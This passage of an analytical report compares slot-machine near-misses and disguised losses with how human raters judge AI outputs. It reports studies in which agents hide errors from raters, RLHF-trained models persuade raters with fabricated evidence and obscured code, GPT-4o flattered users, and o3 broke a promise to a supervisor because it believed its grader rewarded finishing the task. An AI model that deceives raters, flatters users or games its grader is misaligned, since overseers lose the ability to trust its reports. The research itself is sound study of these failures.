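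Palmer and colleagues expected people to find near-misses less pleasant than complete misses, but people rated near-misses more positively in two experiments. This was the opposite of a 2009 finding by Clark and colleagues that Palmer's thesis, *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling* (2022), had set out to replicate. Researchers still often describe near-misses as losses that feel worse but motivate more, as *Trait self-responsibility modulates neural responses to near-miss loss* does in its introduction. The evidence that near-misses motivate more is now stronger than the evidence that they feel worse.

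A person can want another try without judging the last result good. An AI user who gets an almost-right answer may reject it and immediately ask again. Near-misses could therefore increase retries, lengthen sessions and bring users back, even if explicit ratings stay the same or fall. The slot machine evidence is moderately good for the urge to retry and mixed for session length. There is hardly any evidence for return visits, and Kassinove and Schare found no effect when they asked about coming back.

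Near-misses may still affect ratings, though. A rater can find a near-miss more pleasant than a complete miss and still give it a thumbs-down. But when a rater has to choose between two failing answers, a slight liking for the closer one could decide the choice. That choice is reasonable if the closer answer would be easier to fix, but not if it only looks closer.

### What developers report about almost-right output

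Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. The share using AI tools rose from 62% in 2024 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Over the same period, the share with a favourable view of the tools fell from 72% to 60% (ADTmag, 2026). Asked about problems with AI tools, 66% cited solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said debugging AI-written code took more time.

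Almost-right outputs that kept people trying could explain why use rose while approval fell, but so could many other things, including employers who required the tools or newcomers who liked them less. The figures don't show whether an almost-right answer led anyone to try again. "Almost right" also covers code worth repairing, which is a partial return, not a near-miss. The survey does show that developers often get almost-right outputs and recognise them as faulty.

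The pattern did not continue in 2026. Stack Overflow (2026) found that 62% of developers had a favourable view of AI tools, slightly more than the year before. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026) puts the figure for daily users at 71%. Use and approval now seem to go together, perhaps because the tools have improved or because people who like them use them more. Stack Overflow also reports that the share with some trust in AI output rose from 31% to 87%, but much of that rise may come from the question's wording. The 2026 question let people answer that they trusted the output when they could easily check it, and almost half chose that answer.

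In another survey, by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% noticed much less friction in their work than before AI. These answers suggest that developers can keep using a tool while reporting less benefit from it, but they don't show that near-misses are the cause.

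These surveys all ask about tools in general, whereas a rater judges one output at a time. The closest experimental evidence is indirect. The same change can affect retries and ratings differently, as longer waits did in *Worth the Wait?*. The experts' behaviour in *EduPanel* suggests that people don't always lower a rating when they recognise a flaw.

Nobody appears to have tested the near-miss prediction directly on AI users. Researchers could show people failed answers that look either close to success or far from it, with a retry equally likely to work in both cases. They would then record how people rate each answer and whether they try again.

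### When being close is real evidence

Near-misses are useful feedback in a game of skill. A beginner practising basketball free throws misses the hoop completely, then changes technique and hits the rim. The second throw scores nothing, but it shows that the change helped, so the player should keep it and adjust further. Yong (2018) explains that, unlike in gambling, a near-miss in a skilled activity depends on what the person did, so it can suggest what to do differently.

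In a review of pigeon cognition, Zentall (2021) speculates that people respond to near-misses on slot machines because they have learned from skilled tasks that coming close means progress. The review describes experiments in which pigeons chose between two options with equal chances of food, and the birds tended to avoid the one with near-misses. Zentall speculates that pigeons trained on skilled tasks might start to prefer near-misses too.

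Using an AI model resembles both shooting a basketball and playing a slot machine. If a program fails and the user adds the error message to the next request, the near-miss helps improve the next attempt, just as a ball hitting the rim helps a player adjust the next shot. Pressing "regenerate" without changing anything is more like another spin. But even then a near-miss can be informative, because an AI model's chance of success varies from task to task, and an almost-right answer may show that the model can do this one.

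How informative a near-miss is depends on what makes the answer look close. Suppose a program passes 29 of its 30 tests. If it fails the last one because of a date format, it is probably one small change from working. But if that test is the only one that checks the main requirement, the user may have to start again. A polished report built on the wrong data also looks close to success, but none of its conclusions are reliable.

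A developer can check whether looking close predicts success by sorting a sample of failed outputs into those that look close and those that don't, then retrying all of them the same number of times. If 40% of retries work after close failures and 10% after the others, users are right to treat closeness as a good sign. If both figures are 20%, closeness doesn't predict whether a retry will work. The developer should not rely on users' own retries, because users tend to retry the tasks they expect to succeed.

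### Retries and session length as measures of quality

Many products log how often users ask again, how long they stay and whether they return. These figures are easy to collect and don't require users to rate anything, but almost-right failures could raise them whether or not users benefit.

Suppose an AI tool gets 30% of tasks right on the first request. Users retry 40% of the time when a failure looks hopeless and 80% of the time when it looks almost right. The table compares the case where retries never work with the case where each retry has the same 30% chance of success as the first request.

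| Do retries work? | How failures look | Requests per task | Tasks solved | Share of outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Hopeless | 1.5 | 30% | 20% |
| Never | Almost right | 3.8 | 30% | 8% |
| 30% of the time | Hopeless | 1.4 | 42% | 30% |
| 30% of the time | Almost right | 2.3 | 68% | 30% |

Almost-right failures lead users to make more requests whether or not retries can work. The extra requests help users solve many more tasks when retries can work, but when retries never work, users make more than twice as many requests without solving any more tasks. A developer who saw only the number of requests could not tell these situations apart.

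Accurate ratings would not fully solve the problem either. If users approved only the correct outputs, the approval rate would fall from 20% to 8% in the first case, and the developer could at least see that something was wrong. In the second case, the rate would stay at 30% despite the improvement in tasks solved.

Session length is just as ambiguous. A long session may mean that the user found the tool useful enough for a large project, or that they spent an hour on an answer that always seemed to need just one more correction. A short session may mean that the first answer worked or that the user gave up. Return visits are a little more informative, since users have had time to consider whether the tool helped. But users may also return because their employer pays for the tool or because the task is unfinished.

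These logs are much more useful when the developer links them to a check of real quality. For a sample of tasks, the developer can record whether the user ended up with a result that passed the check and how much time the user spent, including on abandoned tasks. If a new version of the tool increases retries, the developer can then see whether it also solves more tasks per hour of users' time.

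## What training does with the raters' errors

Raters' errors distort a developer's report of how good a model is, but they affect the model itself only if the developer also trains on the ratings. The model then learns to produce more of whatever the raters overrated, which can turn a small bias into a large error. A simple formula shows when this happens.

### How selection enlarges a small bias

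Suppose a rating has two parts:

rating = q + b·s

Here q is the output's real quality, s is the strength of a success signal, such as a confident tone, and b is the number of rating points raters add for each unit of that signal. Assume q and s follow bell curves and are independent, so confident outputs are on average no better or worse than hesitant ones.

A developer who generates several outputs and keeps the top-rated one will tend to get an output that is above average in both quality and confidence. The part of the rating gain that comes from confidence is illusory. Its share of the whole gain is

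b²·var(s) / [var(q) + b²·var(s)]

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The bottom of the fraction is the total variance of the ratings, and the top is the part that the signal contributes. When an output scores one point above average, this fraction is the share of that point it owes, on average, to the signal.

Suppose b is 0.5 and s has a standard deviation of 1, so that an output one standard deviation more confident than average gains half a point. If quality also has a standard deviation of 1, the illusory share is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. If the outputs differ less in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the same rater bias produces an illusory share of 0.25/0.34, or about 74%.

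The table shows what happens when the developer keeps the top-rated of 16 outputs. The gains are in points above the average output.

| Standard deviation of quality | Rated gain | Real gain | Real gain with unbiased raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 1.77 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

In the second row, ratings rise by about a point, but real quality rises by only a quarter of that. Because of the bias, the developer also loses about half of the improvement that unbiased raters would have found in the same 16 outputs.

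Choosing from more outputs increases the illusory gain but leaves its share of the rated gain unchanged. With 1,000 outputs instead of 16, the rated gain in the second row would be 1.89 points and the real gain 0.50, so the gap would grow from 0.76 to 1.39.

The same formula applies to the standard version of RLHF, which changes the model instead of picking from finished outputs. The algorithm maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Under the bell-curve assumptions, the best solution raises average quality in proportion to var(q) and the points earned by the signal in proportion to b²·var(s). After training, the model gives every user the stronger signal.

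Random mistakes by raters do less damage than biases they share. If some raters click the wrong button, their errors mostly cancel out over thousands of ratings. But if raters share a preference for confident answers, collecting more ratings only makes the reward model learn that preference more precisely.

In practice, signals like confidence are rarely independent of quality. If confident answers also tend to be better, choosing them improves quality somewhat. But a model might sound more confident by leaving out needed caveats. In the second row of the table, if the correlation between confidence and quality were below −0.6, the top-rated output would on average be worse than a randomly chosen one.

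### When raters see only part of what happened

Even raters with no irrational liking for a signal can reward the wrong outputs, because they can't see everything the AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In its main example, an AI agent installs software by typing commands and can redirect error messages so they never reach the screen. A rater who sees no error has to guess whether the installation worked.

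The modeled rater assigns a probability to each possible explanation of the visible log, then averages their values, weighted by those probabilities. The rater then chooses between two logs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using these estimates in place of the real values. A developer who fits an ordinary reward model to these choices ends up training the agent to make its work look good.

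Suppose a working installation is worth 2 points and a failed one −1. Raters who see a log without errors think there is a 70% chance the installation worked, so they value it at 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1 points.

| What the agent does | Real value | Raters' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the software, leaving a short clean log | 2 | 1.1 |
| Installs it and adds a long log that proves it works | 1.7 | 1.7 |
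| Fails and shows the error | −1 | −1 |
| Fails and hides the error | −1 | 1.1 |

The two failures are equally bad, but raters would prefer the hidden one by 2.1 points, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means they would choose it in 89% of comparisons. Training on those choices would teach the agent to hide its errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

The agent can also raise its rating by giving up some real value to look better, which is called overjustification. In the example, the long log lowers the real value from 2 to 1.7 because the user has to spend time reading it, but it raises the raters' estimate from 1.1 to 1.7. A test for false approvals would miss this problem, because the installation works and the raters value it correctly. To find the problem, the developer would have to compare the long log with the shorter output the agent could have produced.

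Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two problems must occur whenever the agent that looks best to raters is not truly the best. The gap between an agent's estimated and real value equals the average amount by which raters overestimate its work minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. An agent trained to look best has a higher estimated value and a lower real value than the truly best agent, so its gap is larger. Raters must therefore overestimate its work more, underestimate it less, or both.

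The theory generously assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons and a single rater with stable values, who correctly judges whatever is visible. It also assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

Unlike the model rater, real raters might adjust their beliefs to the agent's habits and so judge more accurately. If they discovered that only 20% of clean logs came from working installations, they would value a clean log at −0.4 points, which is right on average. But they would still prefer a hidden error to a visible one, so the agent would still have a reason to hide it.

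The theory also leaves out anything the agent tells the rater about its own work. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI that manages someone's assets and reports that they are growing when they aren't.

### An experiment on trained models and human raters

The theory shows which problems can arise, but not whether ordinary training produces them or how large they are. To find out, Wen and colleagues had people judge outputs from models before and after RLHF.

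For the reading questions, the researchers used Llama-2-7B, a small open model, which chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it once with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and once with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they used Deepseek-Coder-7B. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, in imitation of the raters' own simple tests.

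The raters were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelance site Upwork and 10 students who knew Python. They earned more for correct verdicts than for wrong ones ($3 versus $1.50 in the reading task).

| Training | Change in approvals | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
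| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. The paper's summary gives the rise in false approvals as 24.1% in reading and 18.3% in programming, but these figures are percentage points. In relative terms, the share of failing outputs that raters approved rose by about 60% in both cases.

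In programming, approvals and wrong verdicts rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approvals were mistaken. In the first reading set-up, wrong verdicts rose by more than approvals did, so raters also rejected more of the right answers. They ended up wrong more than half the time.

The raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, an average of 558 seconds of the ten minutes allowed, compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The error rate rose for at least 71% of the raters in each set-up, so a few easily misled raters can't explain the result either.

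Training made the reading model better at defending wrong answers. Before training, its arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. Afterwards, they supported the same answer throughout, with more convincing invented evidence. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of economic statistics the model had fabricated.

The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, with fewer of the small named functions that make a program easy to follow. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on their own simple tests, which the code often passed. In one case, its program passed all of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full suite. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the suite but was less convincing, because its clear structure made its mistake easy to find.

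Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. These models became more accurate, and false approvals rose much less. This suggests that the damage came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### The dispute over the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training code may explain much of this result. They had planned to build on the experiment, but became suspicious when their own copy of the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of its answers.

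Chandna and colleagues found that the reading model had not received most of the text. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them off after 482. When they asked GPT-4o whether each shortened passage still contained enough information to settle the question, it judged that about 86% to 88% did not. The reward models received none of the passage, only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so they could not check a quotation or a fact.

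They then repaired the set-up that used general preferences. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. With these changes, accuracy rose from about 50% to more than 70%. In the original set-up, accuracy had fallen slightly while the reward rose.

Something besides the missing text contributed to that fall. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again while keeping the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not test the new model and prompts separately, so either could explain the difference.

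Their criticism of the programming result is weaker. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read. But the critics did not retrain the programming model, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

They also retrained only one of the two reading set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often raters would approve the repaired model's wrong answers. The model might answer correctly more often but still be more persuasive when it is wrong.

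In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their analysis, the original authors said that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. A reward model without access to the article was meant to represent real raters, who can't check a long article in a few minutes. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so.

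The reply is partly convincing. At a normal reading speed, a rater would get through only about a fifth of a typical passage in the three minutes allowed. But the raters had the passage on screen and could look for a quotation in it, so they had more information than the reward model that stood in for them. Raters' lack of time also doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer the question.

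The selection formula shows why the missing text matters so much. If quality q has its own weight a, the rating is a·q + b·s. A reward model that can't see the passage has no direct way to reward a correct answer, so a is close to zero. If the model being trained can't see the passage, its correct answers are lucky guesses, which training can't make more frequent. The formula's var(q) should count only differences in quality that the model can learn to reproduce, and in this case there are almost no such differences. Either fault pushes the illusory share towards 100%, so the model can raise its rating only by arguing more persuasively.

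The experiment is therefore good evidence about what can happen when a model can't do the task it is trained on. The raters did approve more of its wrong answers. But the 24-point increase is probably a poor guide to what would happen with a model that has the information it needs, because that model can also get better ratings by being right.

A developer can check for this danger before training by having the model answer each question several times and comparing the answers with a key. If the model is sometimes right for reasons it could learn to repeat, raters have real quality to reward. If it is right only as often as guessing would predict, there is probably no real quality for them to reward. When the model is always right, raters also have little besides style to choose between, but there are no wrong answers for them to approve.

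### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward AI systems for misleading people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. The best-documented case of users' approval making a product worse is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

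In its shorter account, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback. In the fuller one, it describes several changes, including the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

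A small change in the mix of rewards can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main reward subtracts 0.1 points for each unit of agreeableness and user feedback adds 0.5. If user feedback makes up 10% of the total reward, each unit of agreeableness lowers the total by 0.04 points. If it makes up 25%, each unit raises the total by 0.05. Training would then push the model toward agreeableness instead of away from it, although neither group of judges had changed its mind.

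OpenAI's tests before the release could not easily catch the problem. The company tried the new version on a small number of users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences between answers and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. But if clicks favour agreeable answers, a more agreeable model will do well both in training and in a test based on clicks. The other evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy.

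Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the model anyway because of positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' impressions were harder to measure than users' clicks, but they didn't depend on whether the model had just agreed with the tester about something personal.

The episode is evidence about feedback from users and shouldn't be applied directly to paid raters. Users who click thumbs-up are often judging answers about their own lives or opinions, and they choose whether to rate at all, while paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions and follow written instructions. These differences may make paid raters less responsive to flattery, but the episode doesn't show this, because OpenAI has not said whether its main reward signal came from paid raters, automatic checks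 or something else.

It is also unclear how much of the change was due to user feedback. OpenAI says only that this feedback probably amplified the change, and calls its explanation an early assessment. It has not published a comparison between versions trained with and without the feedback.

### Models that try to please their grader

Habit is enough to explain the cases so far. Agreeable answers score well, so training makes them more common. A capable model could instead learn to work out what its grader (the person or program that scores its outputs) rewards, and then provide it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

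A model that aims to satisfy its grader is hard to distinguish from one that aims to do what the developer intended, because the two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed about the grader.

The researchers made two copies of a model and trained them further on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. If each copy writes code in the style its documents say the grader likes, the model is favouring the grader's preference over the user's. The researchers used training documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

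They applied this method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
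|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late version mostly did what it thought the grader wanted, whether that meant keeping the promise or breaking it.

The difference between the table's columns, which grew from 16 points to 78, is more informative than the levels. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before, probably because they all discussed honesty.

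The coding tests showed a similar trend. Across 14 evaluations, later versions increasingly followed the grader's taste over that of users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the model's choices changed comparatively little during training, so it had not just become more obedient to everyone.

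The method also gave sensible results on a model already known to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its tests. On one coding feature, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that a weaker cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted much less.

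These graders were automatic, so the study doesn't show that models learn to please human raters in this way. The saved versions of o3 also lacked the safety training that a released model would have. But if a model did aim at its raters' approval, correcting one bias would help less than the selection formula suggests. A model that has only picked up a confident tone should lose that tone once raters stop rewarding it, while a model that looks for whatever raters like would have a reason to find something else they like.

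In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for studying why such traits spread. It measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several models and training procedures. The framework predicts that for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier and simpler mathematical model, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at first, provided training is varied enough.

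Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs during training. On each kind of task, 5% of its outputs use a trick that works only on that kind of task, and 0.1% of all its outputs succeed by working out what the grader wants.

| Kinds of task in training | Rewards for each narrow trick | Rewards for working out what the grader wants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 100 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 |

With 10 kinds of task, each narrow trick is rewarded five times as often as thinking about the grader. That falls to half as often with 100 kinds, because each trick has fewer chances to work while thinking about the grader is rewarded as often as before.

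The same reasoning might apply to success signals. A confident tone can impress raters on medical questions, legal summaries and code, while an invented quotation helps only where raters expect a quotation. Training on varied tasks might therefore favour signals that work across many kinds of task. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on ratings from a few kinds of task and another on the same number of ratings from many kinds, then comparing how much more confident each copy's wrong answers had become.

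## Changing the signals: what happened when losing spins stopped sounding like wins

Training can enlarge any bias that raters share, so developers have good reason to fix a misleading signal before they collect ratings. They can remove it, replace it with an accurate one, or show the net result. On a slot machine spin that costs 90 cents and pays back 40, the machine could stay silent, play a sound that means a loss, or display "−50 cents". Researchers have tried the first two remedies on players, and regulators have written rules based on the first and third.

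### Silence and a negative sound

In *Using Sound to Unmask Losses Disguised as Wins in Multiline Slot Machines*, Dixon, Collins and colleagues (2015) divided 157 people into three groups. Each person played 300 spins on a simulator and heard only one version of the sounds. Afterwards, players labelled 20 outcomes as wins or losses, then estimated how often they had won more than they staked.

| Group | Sound after a disguised loss | Sound after a full loss | Result |
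|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Jingle | Silence | Most players called disguised losses wins and overestimated their wins |
| Silent | Silence | Silence | Barely better than the standard group |
| Negative sound | "Raspberry" | "Raspberry" | Most players called disguised losses losses, and their win estimates were accurate |

The silent group's result is hard to explain if players use sound to tell wins from losses. Once the disguised losses were muted, every win had a jingle and every loss was silent, so players relying on sound would have classified every spin correctly. Scarfe and colleagues suggest that the colourful animations, which stayed on, kept misleading players. But in their own experiments, the animations also stayed on with the raspberry. Perhaps players notice a sound that means "loss" more readily than a missing jingle, especially when most spins are silent.

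The labelling task may have widened the gap between the groups' estimates, because players had just decided whether spins of this kind counted as wins. The bodily measures were mixed, so the evidence for the negative sound comes from what players said. Skin conductance was about the same after disguised losses as after full losses, unlike in the 2010 experiment, but players' hearts slowed more after wins and disguised losses than after full losses.

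### The same two games in different orders

Scarfe and colleagues ran two experiments in 2020, with 73 and 70 psychology students, most of whom played slot machines only a few times a year. Each student played one game with the standard sounds and one with negative sounds, and about half began with each. Each game had 200 spins: 134 full losses, 39 disguised losses and 27 true wins.

In the first experiment, the raspberry followed both full and disguised losses, so students heard it on 86.5% of spins. In the second, it followed only disguised losses, or 19.5% of spins. The table shows students' average estimate of the number of wins in each game.

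| Raspberry after | Began with standard: standard game | Began with standard: negative game | Began with negative: negative game | Began with negative: standard game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 50.0 | 38.2 | 45.7 | 44.2 |
| Disguised losses only | 49.4 | 38.5 | 49.9 | 52.9 |

For students who began with the standard game, the negative sound halved the overestimate, from about 23 wins to 11. It made no significant difference for those who began with the negative game. No group's average estimate was close to the actual count of 27 wins.

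The simplest comparison is between the two groups' first games. Neither experiment found a significant difference, but students' estimates varied so much that the comparison is imprecise. Combining the published averages and spreads from both experiments suggests that the negative sound lowered first-game estimates by about 2 wins, with a margin of error of roughly ±11. Students also gave both estimates at the end of the session, so they had already heard both versions when they estimated their first-game wins.

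### Whether people need a contrast

Scarfe and colleagues think the order mattered because these students had little idea how often a slot machine normally plays a jingle. Those who began with the standard game came to expect frequent jingles, so the raspberries in their second game stood out and made them look more closely at the payouts. Those who began with the negative game had no such expectation. The researchers suggest that the change to frequent jingles in their second game made them suspicious, so the disguise did not work in either game.

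The last step does not fit the figures. Students who recognized the disguised losses in both games should have estimated about 27 each time, but their averages ranged from 44 to 53.

Another explanation doesn't involve contrast. Suppose the negative sound lowers estimates by 6 wins, and students also report 5 fewer wins for whichever game they play second. Estimates would then fall by 11 from the first game to the second for students who began with the standard game, and rise by 1 for those who began with the negative game. These match the average changes across the two experiments. Any two changes could be split this way, so the match isn't evidence for this explanation, but it does mean that the design can't distinguish between the explanations. In the second experiment, the effect of the sound did not even differ significantly between the two orders.

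Players in the 2015 study heard only one version and still gave accurate estimates, which also counts against the idea that players need to hear a contrast between versions. It is unclear why the students who began with the negative game did so much worse. They had played another 200 spins before giving their estimates and had not labelled any outcomes first, and either difference might be responsible. Researchers could test this by giving each person one version and asking for the estimate immediately, with no labelling beforehand.

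Pauses between spins are better evidence because the researchers recorded them during play. In both experiments, the negative sound made first-game pauses after disguised losses less like pauses after small wins. The evidence that it also made disguised losses feel more like full losses is weaker. In the first experiment, pauses after disguised losses and full losses were closer in length with the negative sound, but students also paused longer after full losses, possibly because they were waiting for the raspberry to finish. In the second experiment, where full losses were silent, the negative sound brought the two closer only in the second game.

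### The cost in enjoyment

Students who moved from the standard game to the negative one enjoyed it less and felt less absorbed. On a five-point scale, their positive feelings fell from 2.5 to 1.9 in the first experiment and from 2.8 to 2.2 in the second. Scarfe and colleagues had cut the number of raspberries for the second experiment, partly to make the game more pleasant. Negative feelings rose less than in the first experiment, but positive feelings fell by about the same amount.

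Students who began with the negative game enjoyed it about as much as those who began with the standard game enjoyed that one. They rated enjoyment straight after each game, so this comparison is cleaner than the one for win estimates. The contrast between the two games therefore seems to explain the loss of enjoyment better than it explains the change in estimates. People may mind a missing jingle more if they are used to hearing it.

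Scarfe and colleagues doubted that regulators, operators or game designers would adopt a sound that made play less enjoyable. Designers have a commercial reason to be reluctant, because most players in the 2013 experiment preferred the game with winning sounds.

### Rules against celebrating losses

Regulators have generally removed the celebration without requiring anything in its place. The Gambling Commission's *Online games design and reverse withdrawals*, announced in February 2021, bars online slot games in Britain from celebrating a return at or below the total stake. The rule took effect on 31 October 2021 and covered both old and new games.

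The Commission's reasons were that players should be able to tell whether they have gained or lost, and that signalling wins too often might put them in a "hot state" associated with harm. Of the operators that took a position, 22 opposed the rule and 17 supported it. Seven expected the changes to take more than a year, and one complained that the line between information and celebration was vague.

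A game may still show the amount paid, display the winning lines briefly and play a short sound. The original guidance said that this sound should be distinguishable from the sound of a true win. The Gambling Commission dropped that line in *Proposal 4*, which extended the ban to all online casino games from 17 January 2025. Operators had worried that they would have to add a second sound to games that had only one. Some respondents wanted games to use the word "loss", or the Commission to prescribe a sound for returns below the stake. The Commission encouraged operators to make losses clear but did not require it, and its current *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* do not require it either.

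Australian rules have moved in the same direction. The Tasmanian Liquor and Gaming Commission's *Tasmanian Gaming Machine Standards* (2025) banned congratulatory messages when a play paid less than the bet, but sounds were only to receive "close regulatory scrutiny". The 2026 version allows congratulatory sounds, messages and animations only when the total prize exceeds the bet, and limits any other sound to one second. If a player bets $5 and a bonus round pays $1, then $2, then $2.50, the machine may play congratulatory effects only after the third payment. The new standards apply to equipment submitted for approval from 6 July 2026, so machines approved earlier can stay as they are.

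Unlike the silent condition in the 2015 experiment, these rules also cover visual effects, so they might work better than muting did. In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) compared the six months before and after October 2021. Sessions longer than an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9% of all sessions, and the share of players who said they enjoyed online slots did not fall. But the evaluation could not isolate the effect of the ban on celebrations, because the Commission had introduced slower spins, a ban on autoplay and a display of players' losses at the same time, and some companies had already changed their games voluntarily. The Commission also did not ask players how often they thought they had won, so the evaluation did not measure the misjudgement that the ban on celebrations should correct.

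Some games still presented losses as wins in 2025. In *Behavioural risk audit of scratchcards and instant win gambling games*, Collerton, Faluvegi and colleagues (2025) examined ten operators' apps in April and May and found joyful sounds and flashing animations even when the payout was less than the stake. The findings do not prove that anyone broke the rule, because the games are not named and the technical standards do not legally bind the National Lottery, which was one of the ten operators.

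Their audit also gives a reason not to rely on silence. Ordinary losses often produced little or no reaction, which the auditors say could leave players unsure whether the game had taken place. Other games marked a loss with sad music and "Better luck next time", which made the loss clear but also invited players to continue. Collerton and colleagues recommend research into how best to mark losses.

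### Showing the net result

Britain also requires games to display the player's net position, which the law firm Harris Hagan describes as total winnings minus total losses since the session began. This figure can correct a player's impression of the whole session, but players can't tell from it whether the last spin made money unless they remember the previous figure.

The net result also has to be noticeable. In the apps that Collerton and colleagues audited, some screens made the balance or the amount won more prominent than the net result. Before the rule took effect, 86% of online slots players in the Commission's surveys said they were aware of how much they spent, and 84% said so in March 2022. The question was a poor test of the display because it covered play over the past year and because players may think they are aware when they aren't.

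The wording of the figure may matter too. *Sludge, dark patterns and dark nudges* (Newall, 2025) describes research in which people understood "this game keeps 10% of all money bet" better than the equivalent "this game has an average payout of 90%". The first wording, which states the loss directly, also led people to think their chances of winning were lower. Showing students both counters was not enough in Graydon's experiment, and "−50 cents" might be clearer than a payout of 40 cents beside a stake of 90.

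Correcting a belief may not change what people do. In a trial reported in *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players* (Arshad, Lakew and colleagues, 2026), Norway's state gambling company randomly assigned 18,981 new casino customers to a 49-second video, a three-question quiz or neither. One quiz question asked how many casino winnings are "negative". Neither the video nor the quiz changed how much customers gambled compared with the control group, although the trial did not measure whether their beliefs had changed. Only 7% of customers finished the video when it was optional, compared with 98% when they had to watch it before playing. If an AI developer makes guidance for raters optional, few of them may read it.

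### From losing spins to failed AI outputs

Clearly marking the checks that an AI's work failed may help raters more than hiding its claim of success. This is an inference from the slot machine experiments, mainly the one from 2015. If a coding tool hides the line "task complete", the rater still sees tidy code and a well-organised summary, much as players still saw the dancing symbols. Hiding the line also doesn't show the rater what went wrong, whereas adding "3 of 34 tests failed" would.

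The evidence from AI outputs fits the first half of the inference. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, AI judges accepted failing code about equally often with and without the agent's final message, so hiding the message would have done little to prevent those errors. Human raters might respond differently, especially if they can't read the code.

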